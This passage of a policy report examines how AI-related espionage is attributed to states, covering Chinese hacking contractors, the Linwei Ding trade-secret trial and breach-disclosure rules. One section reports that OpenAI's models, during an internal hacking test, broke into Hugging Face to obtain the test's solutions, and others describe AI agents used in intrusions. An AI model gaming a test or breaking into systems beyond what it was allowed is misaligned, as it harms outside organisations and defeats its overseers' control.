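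Under the stricter test, a government could pay a hacking company for years and still not be legally responsible for a theft the company committed on its own initiative. That standard is too strict for counting espionage cases, but not every theft by a state's contractor should be counted as state-directed. Canfil (2016) argues in *Honing Cyber Attribution* that states are likely to have backed attacks under a much narrower range of conditions than people usually think.

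### Contractors and criminals

In February 2024 somebody posted several hundred internal files from i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, on the code-sharing site GitHub. The files included contracts, staff chats and sales material, and showed that i-Soon competed for government work and that its employees complained about their pay. Its customers included China's police and the Ministry of State Security. Such files are unusually good evidence of the link between hackers and a government because they record who was paying, and they also show how commercial that link can be.

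In March 2025 the US charged eight i-Soon employees and two Chinese police officers. According to the Justice Department, i-Soon worked with at least 43 different bureaus of the two security ministries and charged the equivalent of about $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. The ministries requested some of these intrusions. In other cases i-Soon broke in on its own initiative and then sold the stolen data to the ministries, or tried to.

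The requested intrusions are state-ordered on Healey's scale, and also meet the legal test if the allegations are true. The speculative ones are harder to place. When the company broke in, no official had asked for that victim's data, and perhaps no official ever bought it. "State-encouraged" seems the closest category, since the ministries maintained a market that rewarded such thefts. International law can make a state responsible for an act it later adopts as its own, but quietly buying the stolen data probably isn't enough.

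The speculative thefts still count as espionage, because the data was meant for a state, and they might be economic espionage under US law if the data included trade secrets. But they weren't state-directed, and the traces inside a victim's network could match those of a commissioned break-in. To tell them apart, an investigator would need to know whether the request came before or after the theft.

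Prosecutors announced a second set of charges the same day, accusing two hackers, Yin Kecheng and Zhou Shuai, of breaking into US technology companies, defence contractors, universities and other organisations for profit. The prosecutors said only some of the buyers of the stolen data had connections to the Chinese government and military. Zhou allegedly sold some of the data through i-Soon. A government could therefore obtain an American company's files through two intermediaries without ever having heard of the company.

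The security firm FireEye reported in 2019 that the group known as APT41 spied for the Chinese state and also robbed video game companies, apparently for its own profit. In the robberies, it used malware that Chinese groups normally reserve for spying. The gaming attacks tended to happen later in the day, which FireEye took as a sign of moonlighting. US charges in 2020 linked some of the group's alleged members to ransomware and described one of them boasting that connections to the Ministry of State Security would provide protection.

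If APT41 broke into an AI developer, correctly identifying the group would not show whether it was working for the state or for its own profit. The choice of files might. Stolen account credentials would suggest that the group planned to resell them, while months of quiet access to research documents would suggest a government customer, although a contractor could also collect such documents before it had a buyer.

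In August 2026 the US seized web domains belonging to a contractor group that the FBI calls QTFY. According to Lee's *Dark models* (2026), the group was active from 2018 to 2026 and worked for a company in Nanjing whose clients included the Ministry of State Security and the Chinese military. This client list makes state involvement very plausible, but it doesn't show which client wanted a given break-in, or whether any of them did.

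### An intruder with nobody at the keyboard

Hugging Face disclosed its July 2026 breach five days before OpenAI admitted responsibility. *OpenAI Claims Its AI Models Went Rogue and Hacked Another Company* (Palmer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models broke in during an internal test of their hacking abilities, to find the test's solutions.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said afterwards that the company had suspected a leading AI laboratory because the agent was so sophisticated. The company was right, but the targets would have done little to confirm its suspicion. A spy might well want internal datasets from an AI platform, and few investigators would have guessed that a model was trying to cheat on a test.

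OpenAI's admission settled the case. It was strong evidence because OpenAI had little to gain by falsely blaming itself, but states seldom admit to their own spying. The Congressional Research Service ranks sources of attribution from court findings at the top down to "conjecture", which includes victims' claims about who attacked them. The ranking has no obvious place for a culprit's confession.

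OpenAI started the test that led to the break-in at Hugging Face, but nobody at OpenAI chose Hugging Face as a target. An intelligence agency could similarly run an operation in which its AI agents broke into a laboratory and stole from it without any official having ordered the theft. The closest of Healey's grades is "state-rogue-conducted", though Healey had disobedient people in mind.

### Do AI agents hide the hacker's habits?

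Much of the evidence that links break-ins to known groups comes from human habits, such as reusing code, working regular hours and making typing mistakes. An AI agent can work through the night, write new code for each victim and produce fluent text in any language. If hackers give enough of their work to AI agents, the clues analysts have relied on for two decades could become scarce.

Lee, of the US think tank Institute for Security and Technology, describes an attack in July 2026 in which up to eight AI agents mapped 21 Taiwanese government systems over four days. The attackers had built the tool from open-source software. Dream, the Israeli firm that analysed the attack, could not determine which AI model they had used. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the intrusion but did not name a source.

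Another of Lee's examples, however, suggests that analysts can still recognise some groups that use AI. The Taiwanese firm TeamT5 reported in August that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks after they began using DeepSeek and other open models for reconnaissance and to write malware. TeamT5 must have been able to recognise the groups to report this. Agents may not change which servers a group rents or whom it attacks, and Trend Micro expects choice of victims to be among the patterns that persist. But unrelated hackers who use the same agent software may start to look alike, which could lead analysts to blame a known state group for someone else's work.

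The main counter-argument is that using an AI agent can create a new source of evidence. A hacker who uses a model on a company's servers leaves that company with a record of the instructions, the account and the times of use. This record can be better evidence than anything on the victim's network, because the instructions may reveal what the hacker was looking for. Anthropic's 2025 report on a hacking campaign that used its Claude models relied on such records.

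But the records help only if the provider keeps them, looks at them and tells somebody. Lee argues that operations using Chinese AI are harder to trace because the companies behind the models don't report criminal misuse. If hackers download an open model and run it on their own machines, no provider has a record. State hackers who worry about exposure have an obvious reason to do that, so providers will probably catch careless hackers more often than careful ones.

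## Inferring a state's hand behind an insider's theft

The most instructive public case of insider theft in AI involves Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. Prosecutors obtained years of Ding's private messages, and a jury concluded that he meant to benefit the Chinese government. The trial judge later ruled that the evidence could not support that conclusion.

### Ding's second career

Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google in 2019 and worked on linking thousands of AI chips into a single supercomputer. The Wire China, a news site that covers Chinese business, has published the fullest account of his trial. According to the site, Ding began talking to a recruiter in China in August 2020 and was put in touch with six companies, with little success. One of them, Meituan, thought he had too little experience developing chips.

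The recruiter then introduced Ding to the chairman of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi, a startup working on data security and encryption, and the two spoke by video in May 2022. On May 21 Ding converted 129 files of notes into PDFs and uploaded them to his personal Google account. The notes contained text and screenshots pasted from Google's internal documents, and the pasting had removed the labels that Google's monitoring software relied on. In June Rongshu offered him the post of chief technology officer at about $14,000 a month. He accepted and kept his job at Google.

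After OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, Ding and the chairman planned a supercomputer that could train language models. They called the project Zhisuan and pitched it to three private investment firms in April 2023, but none invested. Ding left Rongshu that month, at about the time his uploads stopped, and carried on alone. He won a place at MiraclePlus, a Beijing startup incubator that takes a 7% stake in each company it accepts. Prosecutors said he had set up an email account in a Google vice president's name to give himself a reference.

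Ding's reported dealings with state bodies came later. In October 2023 he incorporated Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. In early November he told the founder of MiraclePlus that Lingang Group, a state-owned company in Shanghai, would invest 10 million yuan and supply computing power if the founder also took part. He met officials at a government-sponsored industrial zone in Chongqing. Around early December he applied to a talent programme overseen by Shanghai's Xuhui district, writing that he planned to help China build world-class computing infrastructure.

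That December Ding also downloaded the stolen files to his own laptop, and on December 26 he gave notice. Google had questioned him earlier in the month about 66 uploads, but closed the matter after he signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential files. Google learned about his startup, Zhisuan, only from a tip that he had presented it in Beijing. An insider secretly working for an intelligence service would have had no reason to give that presentation. Spies are therefore probably underrepresented among the insiders who get caught, compared with aspiring founders.

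### How much did he take?

Published figures for the size of the theft range from 105 documents to 14,000 pages:

- Prosecutors first alleged more than 500 files and later more than 1,000, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026).
- The government's total by 2026 was 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, as reported in Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.
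- The Wire China gives more than 1,200 documents and 14,000 pages, of which prosecutors said 2,425 pages contained trade secrets.
- Prosecutors identified 105 documents as trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).
- The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* refers to "more than two thousand pages" of confidential information.
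- The Hacker News (2026) reported "over 2,000 documents".

Most of these figures are compatible, because some cover everything Ding uploaded and others only the alleged secrets. The last one looks like a page count mislabeled as a document count. Prosecutors sorted the secrets into seven categories and charged each twice, once as theft and once as economic espionage, so the 14 charges don't measure the amount of material either.

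### Why the judge threw out the espionage counts

Prosecutors charged Ding with four counts of theft in March 2024 and expanded the case to seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage in February 2025. In January 2026 the jury took less than three hours to convict him on all 14 counts. It evidently wasn't persuaded by the defence's argument that documents open to more than 160,000 Google workers could not be trade secrets.

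Judge Vince Chhabria upheld the theft convictions on June 29. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026), he found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan. On August 20 he acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. Miller's *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction* (2026) reports that Chhabria called the case "the rare criminal trial" in which the government had won a conviction without enough evidence for one element of the crime.

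The judge's reasoning, as it appears in extracts from the rulings and in his remarks at two earlier hearings, runs roughly as follows:

1. The thief's intent or knowledge that a foreign government will benefit must exist at the time of the theft.
2. Ding stole the secrets when he uploaded them, between May 2022 and April 2023.
3. The download in December 2023 was not a second theft, because it only moved information he had already stolen. Nor had prosecutors told the jury that it was one.
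4. The evidence that he wanted to work with state bodies dates from September to December 2023.
5. What he wanted that autumn doesn't prove, beyond reasonable doubt, what he had wanted by the spring.

Chhabria also objected that nothing at trial tied Ding's colleagues in China to the government or showed that Ding meant to give the secrets to anyone in government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). In his view, even the autumn evidence suggested only an intent "to make money off the Chinese government". This objection seems weaker than the argument about timing, since a government can benefit from something it pays for. In 2025 Chhabria himself had allowed the espionage charges to go to trial, partly because Ding's company was marketing its services to city governments and public universities.

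The prosecution replied that Ding had the plan from the start. Prosecutor Casey Boome argued at the June hearing that a reasonable jury could find that Ding had conceived of working with Chinese state bodies "as far back as May 2022", Courthouse News reported. At the May hearing, according to Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*, Boome said it would be "remarkable" to hold that no rational juror could believe Ding had spent months planning what he later did.

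The chronology supports the judge's view, though Boome had a point, because people usually plan before they act and juries often infer earlier intentions from later conduct. Ding had uploaded 55 of the 105 alleged secrets by the end of July 2022, when the company he was about to join worked on encryption and Zhisuan did not exist. The inference is more plausible for the last uploads, in early 2023, but the investors he is known to have courted then were private. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026), the prosecution itself argued in closing that Ding uploaded more files when potential investors asked for technical detail, which sounds like an attempt to raise money.

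The clumsiness of the theft also counted in Ding's favour. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reported that the judge found it "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". A theft planned by an intelligence service would probably have gone more smoothly, though such services also have clumsy agents.

### The sentence and the sanctions

On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports restitution of nearly $190,000 and a fine of $2,500, while Business Today reports a fine of $25,000. The defence had asked for three months of home confinement, arguing that Google had lost nothing.

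Prosecutors can win a long prison sentence without proving a link to a state. According to the Justice Department, Chenguang Gong, an engineer who transferred more than 3,600 files from a company in the Los Angeles area, got 46 months after pleading guilty to one count of trade secret theft. The stolen technology included systems for detecting nuclear missile launches.

On October 19 the US State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities over the Ding case. VOA Chinese (2026) lists them as Zhisuan, MiraclePlus, two MiraclePlus funds and a partnership that one of the funds owns. The sanctions law covers foreigners who take part in or benefit from a significant theft of American trade secrets, whether or not a government is involved. MiraclePlus was sanctioned although prosecutors had said that Ding deceived it to get in. The list does not include Lingang, the state-owned company that had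 offered to invest.

The sanctions therefore add nothing to the evidence against the Chinese government, though they could easily appear to. VOA Chinese's report on them mentions the January espionage verdict but omits the August acquittal, so a database compiler who relied on it would record seven espionage convictions that no longer stand. The seven theft convictions could still change because Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

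### What an espionage conviction proves

Even if Chhabria had let the whole verdict stand, it would not have shown that the Chinese government directed the theft, because the law doesn't require prosecutors to prove that.

The clearest ruling on this point concerns Xiaoqing Zheng, an engineer at GE Power who took files on turbine technology while launching businesses in China. Zheng sought funding and partnerships from Chinese government bodies, and a jury convicted him of conspiracy to commit economic espionage. On appeal he argued that the offence requires a foreign government to have sponsored or coordinated the theft. Midpage's *United States v. Zheng* (2024) reports that the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit rejected that argument and held that intent to benefit the government was enough. The Ninth Circuit had already held in *United States v. Chung* (2011) that the defendant's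 intent alone can establish guilt.

Chhabria applied the same rule in June 2025, when he refused to dismiss the charges against Ding. According to Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets*, he added that a thief needn't have disclosed the secrets to anyone, and that the benefit to a government could be reputational, strategic or tactical. But he thought it "dubious" that Ding had meant to benefit China rather than himself. Zheng had also claimed to be acting for himself, but the appeals court found enough evidence to uphold his conviction, so it can be hard to predict whether a court will find that a would-be founder meant to benefit a government.

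An engineer who copies chip designs for a ministry can be guilty of economic espionage even if the ministry has never heard of him and police arrest him before he delivers them. Conversely, an engineer might steal files for a startup without knowing that an intelligence service controls it and asked for them. The state would have directed that theft, but the engineer would lack the intent the law requires.

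A verdict on economic espionage is mainly evidence of what the thief was thinking, so finding out what a government did requires other evidence.

### Which signs point to a state

This table ranks the usual signs of state direction. The multipliers are rough guesses, since nobody has measured them. The order matters more than the exact values.

| Sign | How many times likelier under state direction than private ambition | In Ding's case |
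|---|---|---|
| Messages in which an official asks for particular files | 100 or more | None reported |
| Payment from a state body for the files | About 30 | None reported |
| Talent programme contract signed before the theft | About 5 | Only an application, months after the theft |
| State investor in the thief's company | About 1.5 | One conditional offer, months after the theft |
| Patriotic pitch to investors | About 1.2 | Yes |
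| Nationality | About 1 | Chinese |

Messages that assign a task rank first as evidence of state direction because an official almost never asks someone stealing for private gain for specific internal files. The closest example in Ding's case is from August 2022, when the chairman of Rongshu asked him to tell the company's software group about Google's internal document library. Ding replied that the documents were confidential, but that his knowledge would not be once he had left the job. But the request came from a private employer, and the chairman seems to have been asking for a talk rather than files.

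Payment is nearly as strong evidence if a state body paid for the stolen material. It is weaker if the money came only after the theft, as in i-Soon's alleged speculative break-ins. A salary from a private company is to be expected if the insider acted out of private ambition, although a government could use such a company to hide its payments.

A contract with a talent programme can be strong evidence of state involvement if it came before the theft and obliged the recruit to deliver technology. But the programmes also recruit scientists for lawful work, so membership alone is modest evidence. An application is weaker still, because the applicant approached the state. Ding's promise to help China in his application adds little, since an applicant would have reason to write this whether or not he meant it.

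State investors are common in Chinese technology, so a startup that needs expensive computing power might well approach one even if its founder had stolen nothing. Lingang's reported offer also depended on MiraclePlus's founder taking part, and a government that had ordered the theft would probably not wait for a startup incubator before investing.

US juries and judges have been sceptical of this kind of evidence. Lan Lee and Yuefei Ge, two engineers whom prosecutors accused of seeking Chinese government venture funding for stolen chip designs, were the first defendants to face a jury on economic espionage charges. The jury acquitted them on two counts and could not agree on the other three (Robertson, 2009, *Rare economic espionage case ends in jury deadlock*). A judge later threw out the remaining espionage counts. Even state ownership of the accused company may not be enough for a conviction.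 A judge acquitted the state-owned chipmaker Fujian Jinhua (Daily Journal, *Chinese chipmaker acquitted of economic espionage*), and in July 2026 prosecutors dropped their case against another state-owned company, Pangang, in the middle of the trial.

Appeals to national policy in a business pitch are very weak evidence that a state was behind a theft. Ding's presentations cited China's national AI policies, but founders in most countries tell investors that the government wants their product.

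Several weak signs of state direction can together still be weak evidence. Suppose an investigator initially puts the chance of state direction at 5%, and judges Ding's late application and the offer from a state investor each 1.5 times as likely with state direction as without it, and the patriotic pitch 1.2 times as likely. Together, these signs would raise the chance to about 12%. Even that is too high because the signs are not independent, since a founder who seeks state support is likely to show all three. A genuine message from an official asking for the files, if judged 100 times as likely with state direction as without it, would raise the chance from 5% to about 84%.

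The trial produced no sign of a handler, although investigators had Ding's work devices and a long run of his messages. That absence is also some evidence against state direction, though a careful handler might have used another channel. A government with an agent inside Google's AI chip programme would probably have wanted him to stay there, but Ding spent 2022 and 2023 trying to leave.

On the public evidence, Ding's theft should count as trade secret theft, not as espionage for a state. At most, it fits the "state-encouraged" grade on Healey's scale. China's talent programmes and state funds reward people who bring technology home, and some of those people will have stolen it.

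### Why nationality says so little

A suspect's nationality may do little to show whether a state directed the theft. Most insiders in China-related cases have ties to China, but an engineer who steals files to start a company there is also likely to be Chinese. If 90% of the insiders whom China directed were Chinese-born, and so were 90% of those who stole for their own Chinese startups, a suspect's birthplace would not help tell the two groups apart.

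Nationality is also a poor way to choose whom to investigate. Suppose a company employs 2,000 Chinese-born engineers and Chinese intelligence directs two of them. Anyone who treats birthplace as grounds for suspicion will suspect 1,998 innocent people and miss any spy born elsewhere.

In April 2025, Judge Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case against Ding if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. Ding did steal the files, whereas other suspects had done much less or nothing, so the judge's concern applies more to the espionage charges than to the case as a whole.

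In 2015 the FBI arrested Xiaoxing Xi, a physicist at Temple University, on charges of sharing protected technology with China, but prosecutors later dropped the case. BC Law Magazine's *The China Syndrome* (2017) reports that after the arrest the university put Xi on leave and took away his title, colleagues kept their distance, and he had to pledge his house for bail. His wife, a physics professor at another university, avoided her campus.

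The FBI also spent two years watching Anming Hu, a Chinese-born nanotechnology researcher, after he refused its request to spy for the United States. Prosecutors then charged him with wire fraud and false statements, not espionage. The jury couldn't agree, and a judge acquitted him. According to Times Higher Education's *China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu*, the judge noted that some of the government's evidence showed Hu had not tried to hide his work in China.

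## Why companies that are breached often say nothing

The public learned about Linwei Ding's theft from Google when prosecutors charged him, not from a company announcement. Many thefts never lead to charges. A company that finds an intruder in its network, or an employee copying files, often has no legal duty to tell anyone, so these cases become public only if the company thinks it would benefit from disclosing them or somebody leaks them.

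### The OpenAI breach of 2023

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of its AI technology from a forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. This account comes from two anonymous people who knew about the incident, cited in *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too*, a 2024 *New York Times* report reprinted by The Star.

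OpenAI's executives told the staff about the breach at a meeting in San Francisco in April 2023. They did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They did not tell the FBI or any other law enforcement agency either. They thought the culprit was a private person who had "no known ties" to any foreign state, so they did not consider the breach a threat to national security. It became public more than a year later, although everyone at the meeting knew about it and one employee, Leopold Aschenbrenner, afterwards sent the board a memo about the company's security.

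Who heard about the breach therefore depended largely on who OpenAI's executives thought the hacker was. If they had suspected a Chinese intelligence service, they would have found it much harder to justify not calling the FBI. They may well have been right, but the report gives no evidence for their belief, and "no known ties" is a weak finding because a freelancer who hopes to sell stolen files to a ministry, as i-Soon allegedly did, also looks like a private individual from inside the victim's network. The FBI might have had intercepts or informants that could settle the question, so by not calling, OpenAI gave up its best chance of finding out whether it was wrong.

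OpenAI wasn't alone in thinking the stakes were low. Daniela Amodei, the president of its rival Anthropic, told the newspaper in 2024 that it would probably not be hugely harmful to society if somebody else owned Anthropic's latest technology.

### What a company gains and loses by speaking

US states require companies to notify people whose personal data they lose. No similar law requires a company to announce that it has lost its own training methods. The known cases fit this fairly well. Fireworks AI wrote to its customers because the intruders had been in customers' accounts, while OpenAI, which had lost only its own secrets, kept quiet. The public record will therefore tend to overrepresent criminals seeking customer data relative to spies seeking research.

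Disclosure can also lead customers to leave, investors to sue, and regulators to ask about other weaknesses. US law protects a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret, so a company that admits to poor security may weaken its case against the thief. An early announcement also alerts intruders that the company has detected them, perhaps before it has found all their ways in.

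A company that blames China for a breach risks losing business there, which matters to chipmakers and to software companies with Chinese customers. It should matter much less to OpenAI and Anthropic, which don't offer their models in China, so fear of Chinese retaliation is a poor explanation for any silence from them.

Companies also have reasons to disclose a breach. The authorities may know things about the intruder that the victim doesn't, and other companies can look for the same traces in their own networks. A company that speaks first can also give its own account before others do. But a company that discloses a breach has some reason to blame a state, because people are more forgiving of a business breached by an intelligence service than of one breached by an amateur. These incentives can lead companies to disclose too few thefts and to blame governments for too many of the ones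 they disclose.

### What the studies found

*Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (2018), by Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne, compares attacks that companies disclosed themselves with attacks that companies kept quiet about and outsiders later uncovered. In the month when an attack came to light, share prices fell by about 0.7% if the company had disclosed it and by about 3.6% if outsiders had uncovered it.

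Suppose a company takes these figures at face value and cares only about its share price. Disclosure costs it 0.7% for certain, while silence costs it 3.6% if somebody finds out, so silence costs less on average when the chance of exposure is below about 19%. Ransomware gangs often publish their victims' names to put pressure on them, so those victims can't count on secrecy. A spy has no reason to publish anything, so the chance of exposure after a quiet theft of research files may be well under 19%.

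The true threshold is probably higher. Amir and colleagues think companies hide the more severe attacks. If so, part of the 3.6% reflects the damage from the attacks rather than the concealment. The penalty for getting caught hiding a given attack would then be smaller than the figures suggest, and companies would have even more reason to stay silent.

Other research suggests that investors care mostly about certain kinds of data. Katherine Campbell and colleagues found in 2003 that share prices fell sharply after breaches of confidential information, but not significantly after other breaches. In a larger study from 2021, Shinichi Kamiya and colleagues found that share prices fell about 1% when attackers took personal financial information, and didn't fall significantly when they didn't. Neither study isolates the theft of trade secrets by a state, and no study of share price reactions can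 include attacks that never became public.

The best figure for how many victims report attacks comes from the FBI's infiltration of Hive, a ransomware gang. For about seven months from July 2022, the FBI was inside Hive's network and could see whom the gang was attacking. Christopher Wray, the FBI's director at the time, said that only about 20% of the victims had reported to law enforcement. Most surveys rely on what companies choose to tell them, but the FBI had something close to a full list of Hive's victims.

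The reporting rate for AI espionage could be lower than the rate for Hive, because Hive's victims knew they had been attacked when their computers stopped working, and a victim of espionage may not notice. It could also be higher, because many of Hive's victims were schools, hospitals and ordinary businesses, while a leading AI developer has a large security team that probably knows whom to call at the FBI. Multiplying the number of known AI cases by five would therefore be an unreliable way to estimate the total.

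### Google and the other victims of Operation Aurora

On January 12, 2010, Google announced that hackers had stolen intellectual property in a sophisticated attack from China on its corporate network. It said the attackers had targeted at least 20 other large companies, and later counts went above 30. Google also said it had evidence that a main aim was to read the email of Chinese human rights activists. It did not directly accuse the Chinese government, but it said in the same statement that it would stop censoring its search results in China, even if that meant leaving the country.

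Adobe disclosed an attack on the same day, and a few others, such as Juniper Networks and Rackspace, confirmed that they had been targets. Intel mentioned a "sophisticated incident" at around the same time in its annual report, but didn't say that the two were connected. The public learned about the attack on Morgan Stanley only in 2011, when hackers broke into the security firm HBGary and leaked emails that discussed it. If about 30 companies were victims and fewer than ten confirmed it, then more than two thirds kept silent, even though another victim had already taken most of the risk of going first.

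Google's position was unusual. China brought in only a small part of its revenue, it was already in a dispute with the government over censorship, and the attack on activists' accounts gave it a reason to speak that had nothing to do with trade secrets. Speaking out still hurt its business in China. It moved its Chinese search service to Hong Kong that March and lost most of its market share in mainland China over the next few years. An executive at another breached company with factories or large customers in China could reasonably have seen this and decided to say nothing.

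Even Google's disclosure was incomplete. In 2013 *The Washington Post* reported that the hackers had also reached a database of US surveillance orders, which could have told China which of its agents the Americans were watching. Google had not mentioned this in 2010, and may not have been legally allowed to. Even a widely recorded breach can therefore lack the detail that best explains who was behind it.

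### Which thefts companies must report

Five sets of rules could apply to a theft from an AI developer in December 2026. In this table, a "quiet" theft means someone copies files without anyone getting hurt.

| Rule | In force? | Must a company report a quiet theft of weights? | What about training methods? | Who gets the report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Item 1.05 | Yes, for listed companies | If it is material | If it is material | The public |
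| US critical infrastructure rule (CIRCIA) | Not yet | Probably | Probably, if the loss is substantial | CISA |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | No | No | State emergency office |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Probably not | No | A state office |
| EU code of practice | Yes, for companies that signed | Yes | Unclear | EU AI Office |

Only the SEC's rule makes individual cases public. The SEC, which regulates US securities markets, requires listed companies to announce a material cybersecurity incident under Item 1.05 of a filing called Form 8-K. According to *SEC cybersecurity disclosure rules 2026 update*, a compliance guide, the company has four business days to file and must describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely impact. The four days start when the company decides the incident is material, not when it discovers the incident. The company makes that decision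 itself, though it must do so without unreasonable delay.

An incident is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. This test is hard to apply to espionage because the victim's sales may not change for months after a theft of weights, if at all. If Kamiya and colleagues are right that investors hardly react unless customers' financial data is involved, a company can plausibly conclude that a theft of research is immaterial. Materiality also depends on the company's size. Stolen notes on one chip project may be immaterial to Alphabet, Google's parent, but the theft of a leading model's weights would be hard to call immaterial at a company that sells little else.

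Companies have used Item 1.05 sparingly. ComplianceHub.Wiki's *SEC cybersecurity rules a year of enforcement and investor scrutiny* counts 80 filings about cyber incidents by 54 companies between December 2023 and early 2025, and 26 of those filings were under Item 1.05. Microsoft made one of the early ones in January 2024 to disclose the Russian breach, although it said the breach had not had a material impact. In May 2024, an SEC official asked companies to disclose such incidents under a different, voluntary item.

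The US Attorney General can delay a disclosure that would seriously endanger national security or public safety. The first delay normally lasts up to 30 days, and extensions can bring the total to 120. AT&T announced in July 2024, after two such delays, that hackers had taken records of nearly all its mobile customers' calls and texts. This exception could easily apply to a theft by a foreign state, but it only postpones the announcement.

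Business groups want the SEC to drop Item 1.05. LexBlog, a network of legal blogs, reports that trade associations blame it for premature disclosures that give investors less useful information and lead to class actions. The associations would accept a narrower definition of an incident if the SEC keeps the rule. SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S K* (2026), from financial trade groups, asks for the same relief for foreign companies that report to the SEC. The associations have a point, because early announcements are often wrong, but repeal would remove the only one of these rules that could add a named AI case to the public record.

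The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) became law in 2022, but companies don't have to follow it until CISA, the US cyber defence agency, issues a final rule. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the rule went to the White House for review on October 1, 2026 and was still there on November 10. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies must report incidents to CISA.

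Under the 2024 draft, companies would have 72 hours to report an incident. Poireault (2026), in *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules*, cites an estimate that about 316,000 organisations would have to comply, including most organisations larger than a small business in 16 critical sectors. Information technology is one of the sectors, so the large AI developers would probably have to comply. The draft counts a substantial loss of confidentiality as a reportable incident, which seems to cover the theft of model weights and could cover the theft of methods. The reports would be exempt from freedom of information requests.

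Starks (2026) reports in *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* that separate federal rules, now close to completion, would give government contractors 72 hours to report breaches. The rules cover sensitive government information, so an AI developer with a federal contract would have to report the loss of an agency's documents, but usually not the loss of its own research.

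### The laws written for AI

California's SB 53, a law written for AI developers, does not fill the gap. Since January 2026, it has required developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The definition includes unauthorised access to model weights and their theft, but only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model's weights, the developer would have nothing to report under this provision until somebody was hurt or killed. By then, it could be very hard to show that the stolen copy was responsible.

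The condition makes sense in a law about catastrophic accidents, but it excludes nearly every espionage case of interest. SB 53 does require large developers to publish how they protect their unreleased weights. Starting in 2027, the state will also publish an anonymised annual summary of the reports it receives. A summary with no weight thefts in it would be almost no evidence of whether any had occurred, though people may be tempted to read it as good news.

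New York's legislature passed a broader definition in the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version would have counted theft of model weights as a safety incident if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if no such harm had happened. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the act much closer to California's law, although developers get only 72 hours to report. The amended act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also appears to have adopted California's injury condition.

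The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes furthest. Developers that signed its safety chapter, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their most capable models within five days, and the code specifically mentions the exfiltration of model weights. The reports go to the European Commission's AI Office, which keeps them confidential. European officials might therefore know about a theft that an American laboratory did not have to report to officials in California.

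Suppose the OpenAI forum breach happened again in December 2026, at a developer that had not listed its shares. SEC rules would not apply, CIRCIA would not yet be in force, and the hacker would have taken no weights. The EU code might apply if the breach were serious enough, but the developer could easily argue that it wasn't. The company could probably still keep quiet, as OpenAI did.

### What Anthropic told investors

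Companies that sell shares to the public have to describe their risks, so a share offering can reveal information that a private company would keep to itself. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on October 26 and that the company amended it in early November, adding third-quarter results and new text on AI safety. Risk warnings take up about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

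*The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), a newsletter summary of Anthropic's passages on China, reports that the company describes model weights as high-value targets for state-sponsored espionage. Anthropic also repeats its finding, made with "high confidence", that a Chinese state-supported group used Claude Code in September 2025 to try to break into about 30 organisations. Those organisations were the victims and Anthropic supplied the tool, so the passage is not evidence of an intrusion into Anthropic.

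A warning that spies want the weights also doesn't show how many break-ins have happened, if any. US law limits how far a company can present something that has already happened as a mere possibility. In 2024 the IT company Unisys paid $4 million to settle SEC charges that it had described cyber risks as hypothetical although it knew of two intrusions linked to the SolarWinds hack, which the US government blames on Russian intelligence. But the SEC can penalise a company only for hiding intrusions that the company knows about and that matter to investors.

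Anthropic put off the main training of a new model for more than a month to strengthen its safeguards against weight theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). A month is a long delay in this industry, so the company evidently takes the threat more seriously than Amodei's remark in 2024 suggested. But the delay doesn't show that anyone had broken in. A security audit could have prompted it, or an expectation that the new model would be much more dangerous if stolen.

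Anthropic priced its shares at $83, and trading was due to begin on November 19. As a listed company, it would have to disclose a theft of its model weights under Item 1.05 of the SEC's Form 8-K if it judged the theft material.

### Confidential reports or public disclosure?

People who want better information about AI espionage disagree about whether companies should report thefts to the public or only to the government.

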